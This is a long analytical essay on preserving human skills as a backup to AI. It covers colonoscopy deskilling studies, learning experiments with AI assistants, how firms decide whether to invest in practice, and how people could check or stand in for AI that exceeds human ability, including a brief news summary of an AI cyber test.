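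Caosun and Aral suggest tying part of a manager's bonus to how well their staff can work several years later, much as companies delay share awards. This would help only if the company tested staff without AI, since output with AI rises whether or not they are losing skill. Caosun and Aral's model assumes that using AI always reduces skill, although some workers gain other abilities from it. In the model, people who resume unaided work recover half of their lost skill in about 2.3 years, but this figure follows from a rate that Caosun and Aral chose rather than measured.

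### Workers who can leave

AI can improve by doing better work or by failing less often, and which of these happens affects how much skill a firm keeps. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, call these capability and reliability. In their two-period model, involving workers who are worse at the task than the AI lowers output today but builds skill for when the AI fails.

If workers can't leave, a firm that expects the AI to fail less often involves them less, because it will need their skill less often. The quality of the AI's future work doesn't affect this choice, because the firm uses its workers' skill in the second period only when the AI is down.

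Skill also becomes harder to maintain as AI becomes more reliable, because people in the model learn partly by handling its failures. With the learning and forgetting rates from one of the paper's examples, the firm must involve workers at 57 percent of the maximum to keep their skill steady if the AI fails 45 percent of the time, and at 92 percent if it fails 5 percent of the time. A real firm can avoid this problem by switching the AI off for practice instead of waiting for it to fail.

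When workers can choose between two firms, however, a firm may involve them in the work to attract them, because higher skill earns higher wages later and people prefer a job that builds it. A more capable AI then leads firms to involve people more, because workers have more to learn. A more reliable AI can lead firms to involve people either more or less. Firms also shift their attention from their least skilled workers, who are the cheapest to bring up to a useful standard, to the most skilled of those the AI still outperforms.

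That is encouraging, but it depends on employers paying for the skill. If AI does the task better everywhere and almost never fails, employers may pay little for people who can do it unaided, and ambitious workers will look for jobs that teach them something else.

Workers who can leave may also take their training to a competitor. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that competitive firms won't pay for skills that are useful everywhere, so trainees pay for them by accepting lower wages. Singh and colleagues find that when workers can leave and care little about what a job teaches, firms involve them no more than a firm whose staff can't leave, and typically less. In one numerical example, again with illustrative parameters, one of two identical firms trains its people fully and earns 7.465 per worker, while the other trains nobody, hires from the same pool afterwards and earns 7.732.

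### Harm that falls on others

When a hospital can't read scans, patients suffer most of the harm. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example would bear only $3 million of the $9 million in harm that its smaller programme avoids. The protection is then worth $60,000 a year to the hospital and $180,000 to everyone, including the hospital. The programme costs $160,000, so a hospital that looks only at its own accounts will reject it, although it is worth having.

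*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* finds the same effect in its simulation. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm keeps less than a quarter of the skill it would keep if it bore all the harm. When the checker first fails, the organisation catches 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent. An organisation that bears less than about 3 percent of the harm never invests in skill. Making organisations liable for the damage would narrow this gap, but a court can order compensation only up to what the organisation can pay, and the worst failures may cost far more.

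Competition also discourages firms from preserving competence. Suppose a firm has $100 million in sales and $95 million in costs, including $57 million in wages. If it sets aside 5 percent of working time for practice and hires people to make up the hours, it spends another $2.85 million and loses more than half its profit. A rival that skips practice can charge less every year until an emergency comes, and the careful firm may not last that long. If it does, it could win its rivals' customers, but a government that rescued those rivals would take away much of that reward.

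Each firm can also hope to hire from others that keep the skill, and Caosun and Aral note that no single firm has a reason to stop expertise from eroding across the economy. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that this erosion has already begun. In its account, today's experts get good results from AI because they spent careers building judgement, but the supply of people to replace them is shrinking.

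A minimum that binds every competitor removes much of the disadvantage. US airlines don't lose business to one another by giving pilots the required landings, because all of them have to. Such a rule protects firms only from competitors it covers, so it suits hospitals and power grids, which serve a fixed area, better than software companies that compete worldwide.

### When another safeguard is the better buy

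Human skill is only one protection against a failed system, and often not the cheapest. Suppose the hospital could rent a second AI from an unrelated supplier for $60,000 a year, and that this would avoid $7 million of the harm if the first system failed. At a 2 percent chance of failure, the second AI is worth $140,000 a year, a net gain to society of $80,000, compared with only $20,000 from the smaller practice programme.

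Buying the second AI also weakens the case for keeping radiologists in practice. If their skill would then prevent only another $2 million in losses, it is worth $40,000 a year and still costs $160,000. On these numbers alone, the hospital should buy the second AI and let the skill fade. An organisation with several safeguards should value each one by what it adds to the others.

This conclusion depends on the two systems not failing together. If both learned from the same flawed data, or if doctors stopped trusting diagnostic AI in general, the second system might avoid only $1 million of harm. It would then be worth only $20,000, and the hospital shouldn't rent it. Human skill is worth more relative to a second AI system when there is more reason to worry that both systems would fail together.

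If an outage costs $1 million a week, cutting the repair time from ten weeks to five saves $5 million without anyone having to practise the work. Faster repair doesn't help, however, if the system works as designed and people object to what it does. Stopping the system safely helps in both cases, but only if the work can wait.

Many skills disappear and are never needed again. Caosun and Aral give data entry and template letters as examples of work where full automation beats the old arrangement even after workers have lost the skill entirely. In their model, this happens when the AI alone produces more than the worker could at their best. But the model considers only output in normal times and doesn't include failures. A skill that meets this condition can still be worth preserving if the AI might stop working and the task can't wait, though template letters nearly always can.

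## Keeping skills in work now shared with AI

Caosun and Aral assume in their model that people get worse at a task when AI helps them with it. If this doesn't happen for a given task, an employer has no reason to pay for practice. Whether skills have declined is hardest to judge where people and AI share the work, because the staff still look busy and competent. Researchers have studied this most directly in colonoscopy.

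### Three studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the video around anything that resembles a polyp. Clinics judge doctors largely by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors, with an average of nearly 28 years' experience, at four Polish clinics that installed AI detection software in late 2021. As part of a trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate in these examinations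 fell from 28.4 percent of 795 to 22.4 percent of 648.

The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the decline, but other differences may remain. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for American gastroenterologists, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search. Margondai and colleagues relay another objection, that related measures did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per examination also fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, but varied too much between patients to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas did not change, though the study was too small to detect a fall of a fifth.

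The decline also seems too fast to be caused by forgetting. These doctors still did nearly half of the examinations in the second period without AI, and they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have changed how they searched. Zhou cites an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less far across colonoscopy video when AI was marking it. In a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. A habit like that could do harm in a sudden outage but might soon disappear if the AI were permanently removed.

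Two other studies found no decline:

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | One centre's, without novices | 13, of whom 7 were inexperienced |
| Use of AI | Some days on, some off | In half of the rooms | None, then AI, then none |
| Length of study | 6 months | 3 years | 3 years 7 months |
| What counted | Any adenoma | Any adenoma | Polyps of 5 mm or more |
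| Examinations without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 2,356 | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Detection without AI | 28.4% → 22.4% | No decline | 29.7% → 30.0% |

In the Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the software arrived still found them at a high rate without it, and weaker doctors' rates did not change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. The result is reassuring, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill.

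*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the Norwegian trial. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies before using AI, 100 with it and 100 after giving it up, for a combined total of 5,013 done. The inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9 percent of patients at first, 39.5 percent with AI and 36.3 percent afterwards. The gain that seemed to remain is mainly due to a change in who did the examinations, because three doctors with below-average detection rates did 25 or fewer each in the last phase. The experienced doctors' rates were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent, which are not significantly different.

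Pedersen and colleagues designed their trial to have an 87 percent chance of detecting a rise of five percentage points, but their results for experienced doctors are compatible with a lasting fall from 28 to about 23 percent. The result for inexperienced doctors is even less certain, because they did only 476 examinations in the last phase. The trial would also have missed a decline in doctors' ability to spot polyps smaller than 5 mm. AI did not help the experienced doctors find more, so they may never have come to rely on it.

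Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline was temporary, because the doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work. Alternating can't be the whole explanation, since the Japanese doctors also alternated and did not get worse. Together, the three studies show no consistent sign of a lasting loss, but they can't rule out a moderate one. None of them randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI and then tested everyone unaided, which would settle the question. In a reply printed with the letter by van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish team called its study hypothesis-generating.

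### Skills that people never form

The Polish doctors had the skill before they used AI, but someone who trains with AI from the start may never acquire it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on generative AI, distinguishes this "never-skilling" from deskilling. The difference matters for reversing delegation because a refresher may restore an old skill, while a person who never had it needs the full training.

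The evidence here is stronger because researchers can randomly assign learners. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, that half averaged about 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, so general experience did not protect them from learning less about the new library.

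From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the AI | Quiz score | Time taken |
|---|---:|---:|
| Had it write the code, then worked to understand it | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 min |
| Delegated the coding entirely | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began alone, then relied on it more and more | 35% | 22 min |
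| Had it debug repeatedly | 24% | 31 min |

These scores are rough because they come from 26 people split across six patterns, and the people who sought explanations may already have been keener to learn. But the fastest group finished only a few minutes sooner than people who learned much more.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and longer test with nearly 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. As Riva and colleagues report, students with an unrestricted GPT-4 tutor got grades 48 percent better in practice than students without one, but 17 percent worse in an exam after the tutor was removed. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the loss. Like AccComp's accountants, the students with the unrestricted tutor did not notice the gap in their ability.

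AI can also affect whether people keep trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 adults for three experiments. Some had an AI assistant for most of a roughly 15-minute session, then lost it without warning for the last three problems. Everyone could skip problems without penalty.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group / others | Skipped: AI group / others |
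|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers dropped people who could not solve simple fractions, but in the AI group such people could get through by copying answers. The second experiment tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment was small enough to be due to chance.

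In that second experiment, 61 percent of AI users mainly wanted answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had no AI. The groups had done similarly well at the start, but people chose how to use the assistant.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slow by comparison. Forgetting doesn't explain the effect, since people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. The researchers tested people immediately, so the effect may vanish by the next day. Participants' pay also did not depend on correct answers, so they had less reason to persist than staff who had to keep a hospital running.

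Working with AI can improve people's skills. When 5,172 customer-support agents got an assistant trained partly on the work of the best performers, they resolved 15 percent more problems an hour, and according to Riva and colleagues they kept some of that gain during outages. In a trial with 194 physics students, students learned more in less time from an AI tutor built on good teaching practice than they did in a class. Margondai and colleagues note that calculators improved students' skills in two large reviews of classroom research. They add that generative AI may differ, because it can compose the whole answer, not just do the arithmetic.

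### Time with the AI switched off

The simplest countermeasure is to have people work without AI some of the time. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling such periods, in routine work or in simulation, and auditing doctors' results with and without AI separately. Separate audits are worthwhile even when nobody is sure that skills are fading, because a hospital that tracks only the combined result could not detect a decline like the Polish one.

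Nobody appears to have tested whether AI-off periods protect skill, but the Polish and Japanese studies unintentionally came close. In both, doctors still did about half of their examinations without AI, far more than a hospital would likely schedule as practice. Detection fell in Poland but not in Japan. If the Polish decline is real, unaided work alone does not protect a skill.

One possible reason is a lack of feedback. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma on a day without AI usually never finds out. A clinic could run the software on those days, hide its marks during the examination, and show them to the doctor afterwards.

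How much AI-off days harm patients depends on how much the AI helps. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients with AI and 36.7 percent without. At those rates, doctors would find adenomas in eight fewer patients for every 100 examined with the AI off. But Zhou's own hospital saw no benefit in a three-month trial and stopped using the software, which was easy after so short a time. In Norway, only inexperienced doctors found more with AI. Switching it off may therefore reduce detection more for trainees than for experienced doctors, but trainees also have the greater need to learn.

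### Working before asking

An employer could also require people to do a minimum number of cases alone before they use AI. No study on colonoscopy has tested such a rule. Pedersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that a trainee needs about 325 examinations of men and 539 of women to reach an adequate detection rate, and a hospital could use these figures as a starting point. They nevertheless recommend giving AI to trainees first, because trainees gain most from it. All the trainees in their trial had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so the trial does not show what happens to a doctor who has AI from the first patient.

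Riva and colleagues summarise an experiment with 133 patent lawyers that gives reason for caution. Over three months, AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers'. In a later task without AI, the juniors showed no average gain, and the gains were concentrated among the seniors. Perhaps people need some grounding before they can learn from an AI's work.

A milder rule is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This suits scans, contracts and benefit claims better than live video such as colonoscopy, where the software marks a polyp as soon as it appears. Riva and colleagues report that adding deliberate friction made people less inclined to accept AI recommendations uncritically, although they liked the process less. The research measured decisions made on the day and did not test people's skills months later.

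The nearest evidence on skill comes from *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), in which 124 people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some could buy hints from a simulated AI. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for a hint improved more. After accounting for that, the researchers found no clear link between how often people asked and how much they improved. The participants chose when to ask, so the result does not prove that waiting caused the improvement.

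Recording judgements before consulting AI also gives the employer a running measure of unaided performance without switching the AI off. This matters because Wu and colleagues also found that people's results with AI overstated how well they did later without it. The measure would fail if staff rushed their first answers because they knew better ones were coming. Scoring the first answers would discourage that.

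### Giving people work that AI could do

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that the software that assigns tasks should occasionally give a person one it would otherwise have given to an AI, purely to maintain that person's skill. For junior staff, the software would track what each person can do and choose tasks slightly beyond that. AI agents could help at first by supplying a template or part of the solution, then withdraw that help. The paper also suggests that experts write down their reasons for a judgement, or list how a decision might go wrong.

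This is a proposal, and nobody has reported trying it. It has one clear advantage over a practice session, which is that the work is real and somebody needs the result. But the employer would need to select the tasks carefully. Suppose a reviewer gets 100 cases a year to check alone, and one case in 200 contains a serious fault of the kind the employer worries about. The reviewer would meet such a fault about once every two years, so the employer would have to plant errors or choose the cases deliberately. If the employer leaves that choice to the AI, faults that the AI can't recognise will reach the reviewer only by chance.

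### Changing how people ask for help

Researchers have tested changes to the assistant more thoroughly than any workplace rule. The best example is the hint-giving tutor in the school experiment. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all now have learning modes that guide students instead of just answering. Students can avoid these limits by opening an unrestricted assistant.

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to preserve skills while keeping all of the AI's help available. In August 2026 they had 704 British adults practise fractions with an AI assistant and then take a test without it. The assistant offered guidance and gave full answers only on request. After each exercise, some participants read a short note on how much work they had left to the AI, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for next. Others earned 10 points for a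 correct answer reached alone or with guidance, and 1 point if they had asked for the full answer. A fifth of the participants got both the notes and the points.

| Group | Full answers requested | Score without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% of exercises | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Across the four AI groups, people who got feedback asked for fewer full answers and scored about five points higher. The evidence for this improvement is weak, because the margin of error just includes zero. Their scores were level with those of people who had practised without AI. The points scheme had no significant effect on requests for full answers or on scores. It made people use the assistant less overall, but they asked for the full answer on 63 percent of the exercises where they used it, compared with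 51 percent among people who got only feedback.

The AI-only group did not do significantly worse than the group without AI, so there was little loss for the feedback to prevent. Maier and colleagues think the design of the assistant may explain this. Fewer than 40 percent of the AI-only group ever asked for a full answer, whereas most of Liu's participants used their assistant mainly for answers. If that is right, making people ask twice for a finished solution could be the easiest way to protect their skills. An employer could test this by making it the default for half of its trainees. It is unknown whether feedback would still work after six months, when people have learned to click past it.

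### What organisations have adopted

Professional bodies have begun to write guidance. Pedersen and colleagues point to a 2026 curriculum from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy on using AI safely and effectively. Two Israeli doctors, in a letter published beside one by van de Sande and colleagues, wanted training programmes to add regular sessions without AI. But they warned that professional societies were drafting guidelines based on little evidence.

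Binding rules are much harder to find. The Polish clinics switched their software off on set days, but only for a trial. Airlines must bar pilots who lack recent landings from flying, but nothing in this research describes a hospital or employer that bars staff from a task until they have done enough of it without AI.

Courses in using AI are no substitute for keeping the skills themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors who had completed AI-literacy training. Sánchez also judges that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, and recommends measuring doctors' performance both with and without AI. A hospital can start with these measurements, which would show whether it needs a rule without committing it to a particular one.

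### Many tasks at once

A pilot's practice rule covers one well-defined job, but an office worker may use AI to draft, summarise, calculate, translate, plan and check in one morning. If somebody shares 20 tasks with AI and needs two hours a month to stay in practice at each, that takes 40 hours a month, a full working week. Employers will not pay for that, so they have to choose a few skills whose loss would do serious harm and leave the rest without deliberate protection.

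AI also changes faster than researchers can study it. The Polish data date from the winter of 2021–22 and were published in 2025. The Norwegian trial ended in June 2025, and its results were published a year later. Shen and Tamkin tested a chat assistant that answered questions, but many programmers now hand whole tasks to agents and have less occasion to read the code, so they probably get less practice than the people in the experiment did. A study of today's agents may also be out of date by the time it is published. An employer that wants current evidence has to test its own staff every few months and compare the scores with earlier ones.

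New recruits may have no earlier score. Retesting someone who has used AI since the first day of training would show a steady result even if they had never reached the expected standard. The employer has to compare recruits like this with people who learned the job without AI, and it should record how well those people perform while they are still at work.

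## Whether people can back up AI that exceeds human ability

At some tasks, AI now does better than any human expert. *Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities* treats this as supersession, a trend separate from deskilling. An employer can look for deskilling by comparing new recruits with colleagues who learned the job without AI. Supersession needs a different response, because practice that restores lost skills can't give people an ability nobody has ever had.

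Machines surpassed people at some tasks long before modern AI. Pocket calculators, for example, have been better than anyone at long multiplication for half a century. AI now also surpasses people at tasks that require expert knowledge, and this can happen quickly. Margondai and colleagues report that in late 2023, specialists with doctorates scored 65 percent on a set of hard science questions, while the best AI model scored 39 percent. Within about a year, the leading models had overtaken the specialists. Margondai and colleagues add that people have not regained the lead on tasks where AI has taken it.

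People who perform worse than an AI can still be a useful backup, because the alternative in an emergency is often no service at all. Suppose an AI finds 98 of every 100 cancers on scans and radiologists find 92. If a hospital loses the AI, its radiologists can still find 92 of every 100 cancers, all of which would be missed if nobody read the scans.

A human backup will work only if all of these are true:

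1. People can do some version of the task.
2. That version is good enough to be worth having.
3. They can do it at the volume that others now rely on.
4. They can do it in the time available.
5. Someone can tell that a reversal is needed.

Supersession makes some of these much harder to meet than others, and which ones depends on the task.

### Tasks that people cannot do

Pilots can't control some fighter aircraft without computers. Designers make these aircraft aerodynamically unstable to increase their agility, so a slight pitch of the nose up or down tends to grow instead of dying away. The X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings that first flew in 1984, was an extreme case, and its computers adjusted the controls up to 40 times a second. If a disturbance doubles every 0.15 seconds, it more than quadruples in the third of a second a pilot takes to react, and grows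 about a hundredfold in a full second.

Practice would not enable a pilot to fly the X-29 without computers, because human reactions are too slow. Three simpler analog computers therefore backed up the three digital ones, and if those had failed too, the pilot would have had to eject. The designers accepted this dependence on computers when they chose the aircraft's shape, since manual control would have required a different aircraft.

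Other tasks have no human version because people never did them. Operators of large satellite constellations, for example, use software to plan manoeuvres that avoid collisions among thousands of satellites. They have no retired staff or old manuals to fall back on, and they have not been deskilled, because they never had the skill to do this work themselves.

In such cases it helps to ask what need the task serves and how people used to meet it. Nobody ever screened every card payment for fraud by hand, but shops once telephoned the card company to approve large purchases. A bank could bring that back for its largest payments. The satellite operators have no earlier method to bring back, because the need to avoid so many collisions arose only when the satellites were launched. The closest they could come is to fly far fewer satellites, but bringing thousands down takes much longer than an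 emergency allows.

### How good a human version has to be

People can back up AI much more easily in forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is too small a gap, given the variation between questions, to suggest that either team was better. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

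An organisation that took its forecasting back from AI in mid-2026 would therefore have lost little accuracy, provided it could hire forecasters this good. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a post by the people who run that benchmark, supports this conclusion. It found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of prediction. This evidence is weaker because the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024 and the benchmark extrapolates from those.

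The professionals on Metaculus forecast regularly, and staff who had left forecasting to AI for ten years would probably do worse. The AI systems are also still improving. Professionals took six of the top ten places in Wilson's individual ranking, down from nine the season before. How much accuracy an organisation loses by falling back on people also depends on which AI it uses. When Wilson combined all 274 AI systems into one team, it trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a firm with a mediocre system might get better forecasts by returning to people.

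Some comparisons understate how well people could back up AI. Margondai and colleagues describe a test in which an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80 percent of 304 published medical cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20 percent. The cases were unusually difficult, and the researchers barred the doctors, who were generalists, from using search engines or asking colleagues. A hospital that withdrew its diagnostic AI would still have specialists, who could look things up unless the hospital's network had also failed. The hospital should test its doctors with the tools and colleagues they would have without the AI.

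The hospital should also base the pass mark on patient outcomes rather than the AI's score. If a backup had to come within 5 percent of the AI, doctors who were as good as ever would eventually fail as the AI improved.

### When opponents keep their AI

The skill doctors need to find a tumour stays the same when a hospital gives up its AI, but in a contest such as cyber defence, the skill people need depends on the tools their opponents use.

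The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had AI models try to break into it. AISI's earlier networks contained a weak route for the models to find, but the designers knew of none in this one. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke in on every run that they completed, without human help. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

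A company that stops using AI for defence may therefore face attackers who still have AI this capable. But the test measured attack, so it does not show how much a defender loses by working without AI. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits. No security team was monitoring the network or responding. A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions. AISI could measure how much defenders lose without AI directly by having the same models attack two similar networks, one defended by people with AI and the other by people without it.

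Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Part of the reason is the spread of cheap, capable open models, which anyone can download and run. Attackers would still have their copies if a model's maker withdrew it. Open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, but AISI found that their lag in cyber skills had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. AISI cautions that this finding may not hold for the most recent jumps in ability.

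Cyber defenders may have less AI to give up than attackers do. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) summarises an argument by David Chismon, a senior NCSC official. An attacker's program can check immediately whether an attack worked, whereas defence often has no clear sign of success. Defenders also act on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can do as much damage as an intruder. A person therefore has to weigh each action, and Chismon says organisations can't yet rely on AI agents to defend them. The attacks the NCSC has seen since September also exploited familiar weaknesses, which companies can fix by ordinary means.

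That could change as defensive work grows. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). An engineer who took 15 minutes to decide whether each of a thousand fixes mattered to their company would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. A company without AI could instead install every fix, accepting that some will break things. It would still benefit from the fixes that software makers had found with their own AI.

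Giving up AI unilaterally also puts a trading firm at a disadvantage if its rivals use AI to set prices, or an army if its enemy uses AI to find targets. Rivals could agree to give it up together, but criminals won't join the agreement. A defender that no longer trusts its AI may do better to switch to a different one, or to disconnect any systems it can do without so that attackers have less to reach.

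### How much of the demand people could carry

Even people who match an AI on every single case may be unable to match its volume. Suppose a public advice service once had 200 staff who each handled five cases a day, or 1,000 in all. AI took over, and because its answers were cheap and quick, demand grew to 50,000 cases a day. Then the service has to stop using the AI. Of the old staff, 40 percent come back, at 70 percent of their former productivity. That makes 80 people handling 3.5 cases each:

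share of demand covered = share who return × their productivity ÷ growth in volume = 0.4 × 0.7 ÷ 50 = 0.0056

People therefore cover 280 of the 50,000 cases, or about 0.6 percent. Keeping the staff in practice would help surprisingly little:

| Who returns | Demand has grown 50 times | Demand has grown 5 times |
|---|---:|---:|
| 40% of staff, at 70% productivity | 0.56% | 5.6% |
| All staff, at full productivity | 2% | 20% |

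Even with a perfect practice programme and no retirements, coverage would rise only to 2 percent. If each person handled 3.5 cases, the service would need more than 1,400 people, seven times its old workforce, to handle even a tenth of the demand.

The service would have to turn away more than 99 of every 100 requests, so the result depends on whether the right ones get through. If 250 cases a day are urgent, the 80 staff have just enough time for all of them, but they first have to find them. At one minute per request, sorting all 50,000 would take 833 hours. The staff have only 640 hours in an eight-hour day, so they would run out of time before they had helped anyone.

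The service could instead ask people whether their own case is urgent. If everyone with an urgent case says yes, and so do 3 percent of the others, the staff will have about 1,740 requests marked urgent. If they pick 280 of these at random, they will reach only about 40 of the 250 people whose cases really are urgent.

Rationing on this scale needs a rule that takes almost no time to apply and is hard to abuse. A benefits office could keep an offline list, updated weekly, of households with no other income, and pay those first. Someone has to draw up the list while the AI is still running, and a person should check it, because the office may later distrust whatever the AI wrote.

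The shortfall is less serious if much of the extra demand exists only because the service became almost free. The public once managed with 1,000 answers a day, and 280 is 28 percent of that. People who ask the service to settle trivial questions can go back to guessing. But people come to need some of the extra answers. If other advice centres closed because the AI was better, or a court began to require the service's certificate with every application, 1,000 answers a day would no longer be enough.

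### Seconds, hours and years

A human backup can fail for lack of time in more than one way. A person may be too slow to handle each case, as with the X-29. Someone who needs five minutes to judge a suspicious card payment can't help while the customer is waiting at the till, however accurate their judgment. The bank has to fall back on a fixed rule, such as a limit on each payment, and can use its staff for disputes afterwards.

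People who can work fast enough may still start too late. A security team that leaves at 6 p.m. and returns at 9 a.m. is away for 15 hours, about as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy and far longer than its fastest, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A company that relies on people to respond needs some of them on duty all night, or an automatic rule that cuts off part of the network until they arrive.

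Training new people can also take longer once AI exceeds human ability, because organisations redesign work around what the AI can do. A benefits office might start basing each payment on 300 facts about a household, since its AI can weigh them all in a second. A clerk who returned after ten years would find rules that no clerk had ever applied by hand. Training clerks in those rules would waste effort, so the office would do better to keep a simple emergency rule, perhaps a flat payment for each adult and child, which a temporary worker could learn in a morning.

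### Checking work that people could not produce

People can sometimes confirm an answer they could not have found. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97.

Mathematicians can confirm much harder results in a similar way. In a proof language such as Lean, each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program checks every step. The check works equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, even if no mathematician can follow the argument.

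Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose an airline asks an AI to prove that its scheduling program never gives one pilot two flights at the same time. If the formal version defines "at the same time" as departing in the same minute, the proof can be flawless and the program could still assign a pilot a second flight that departs before the first one lands. The proof checker can't catch this error, but a person who knows scheduling and can read the formal language can, because the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Those are the skills to preserve, and an airline can do so without employing anyone who could have found the proof.

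When a proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose, people have to check the argument itself, which takes a lot of expert time. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five AI systems ten problems and had thirty experts spend two days grading the answers. That is more than one expert day for each of the at most 50 solutions, although the experts also marked writing and citations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted all ten problems for $36 and solved seven, while the best system solved nine. The graders could compare these answers with solutions mathematicians already had, which they could not do for a proof beyond human reach.

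Checking the AI's work also does not replace the AI. If mathematicians stopped using AI, they would keep every proof they had verified and return to finding new ones at their old pace. That slowdown would be tolerable because most theorems are not urgent. An engineer who needs a new proof for each change to a flight-control program could not wait as long.

Most work is harder to check than a proof. If an AI gives an event a 90 percent chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been right, because such events should fail to happen one time in ten. A long record is more informative. If an AI gives 100 unrelated events a 90 percent chance each, and those chances are accurate, 80 or fewer of the events will happen only about twice in a thousand times. People who can't forecast can still keep such a record, but they have to wait for the events, so it is little help with predictions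 about 2040.

When an AI's answer can't be proved correct and its outcome won't be known early, an organisation may have to rely on experts who are worse at the task than the AI. Suppose the AI is right in 99 percent of yes-or-no cases, an expert is right in 90 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. The AI and the expert will disagree on about 11 percent of cases, and the AI will be right in 11 out of 12 of those. An expert who overruled it every time would bring accuracy down to 90 percent. Margondai and colleagues report that in experiments, simply combining people with AI often gives worse results than the better of the two alone.

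The expert can still help detect a drop in the AI's accuracy. If that accuracy fell to 80 percent, the expert and the AI would disagree on 26 percent of cases instead of 11, and a manager who tracked that rate would soon notice. This works only if the experts answer before they see the AI's answer, because even experts tend to follow an imperfect aid's wrong advice, according to research cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*.

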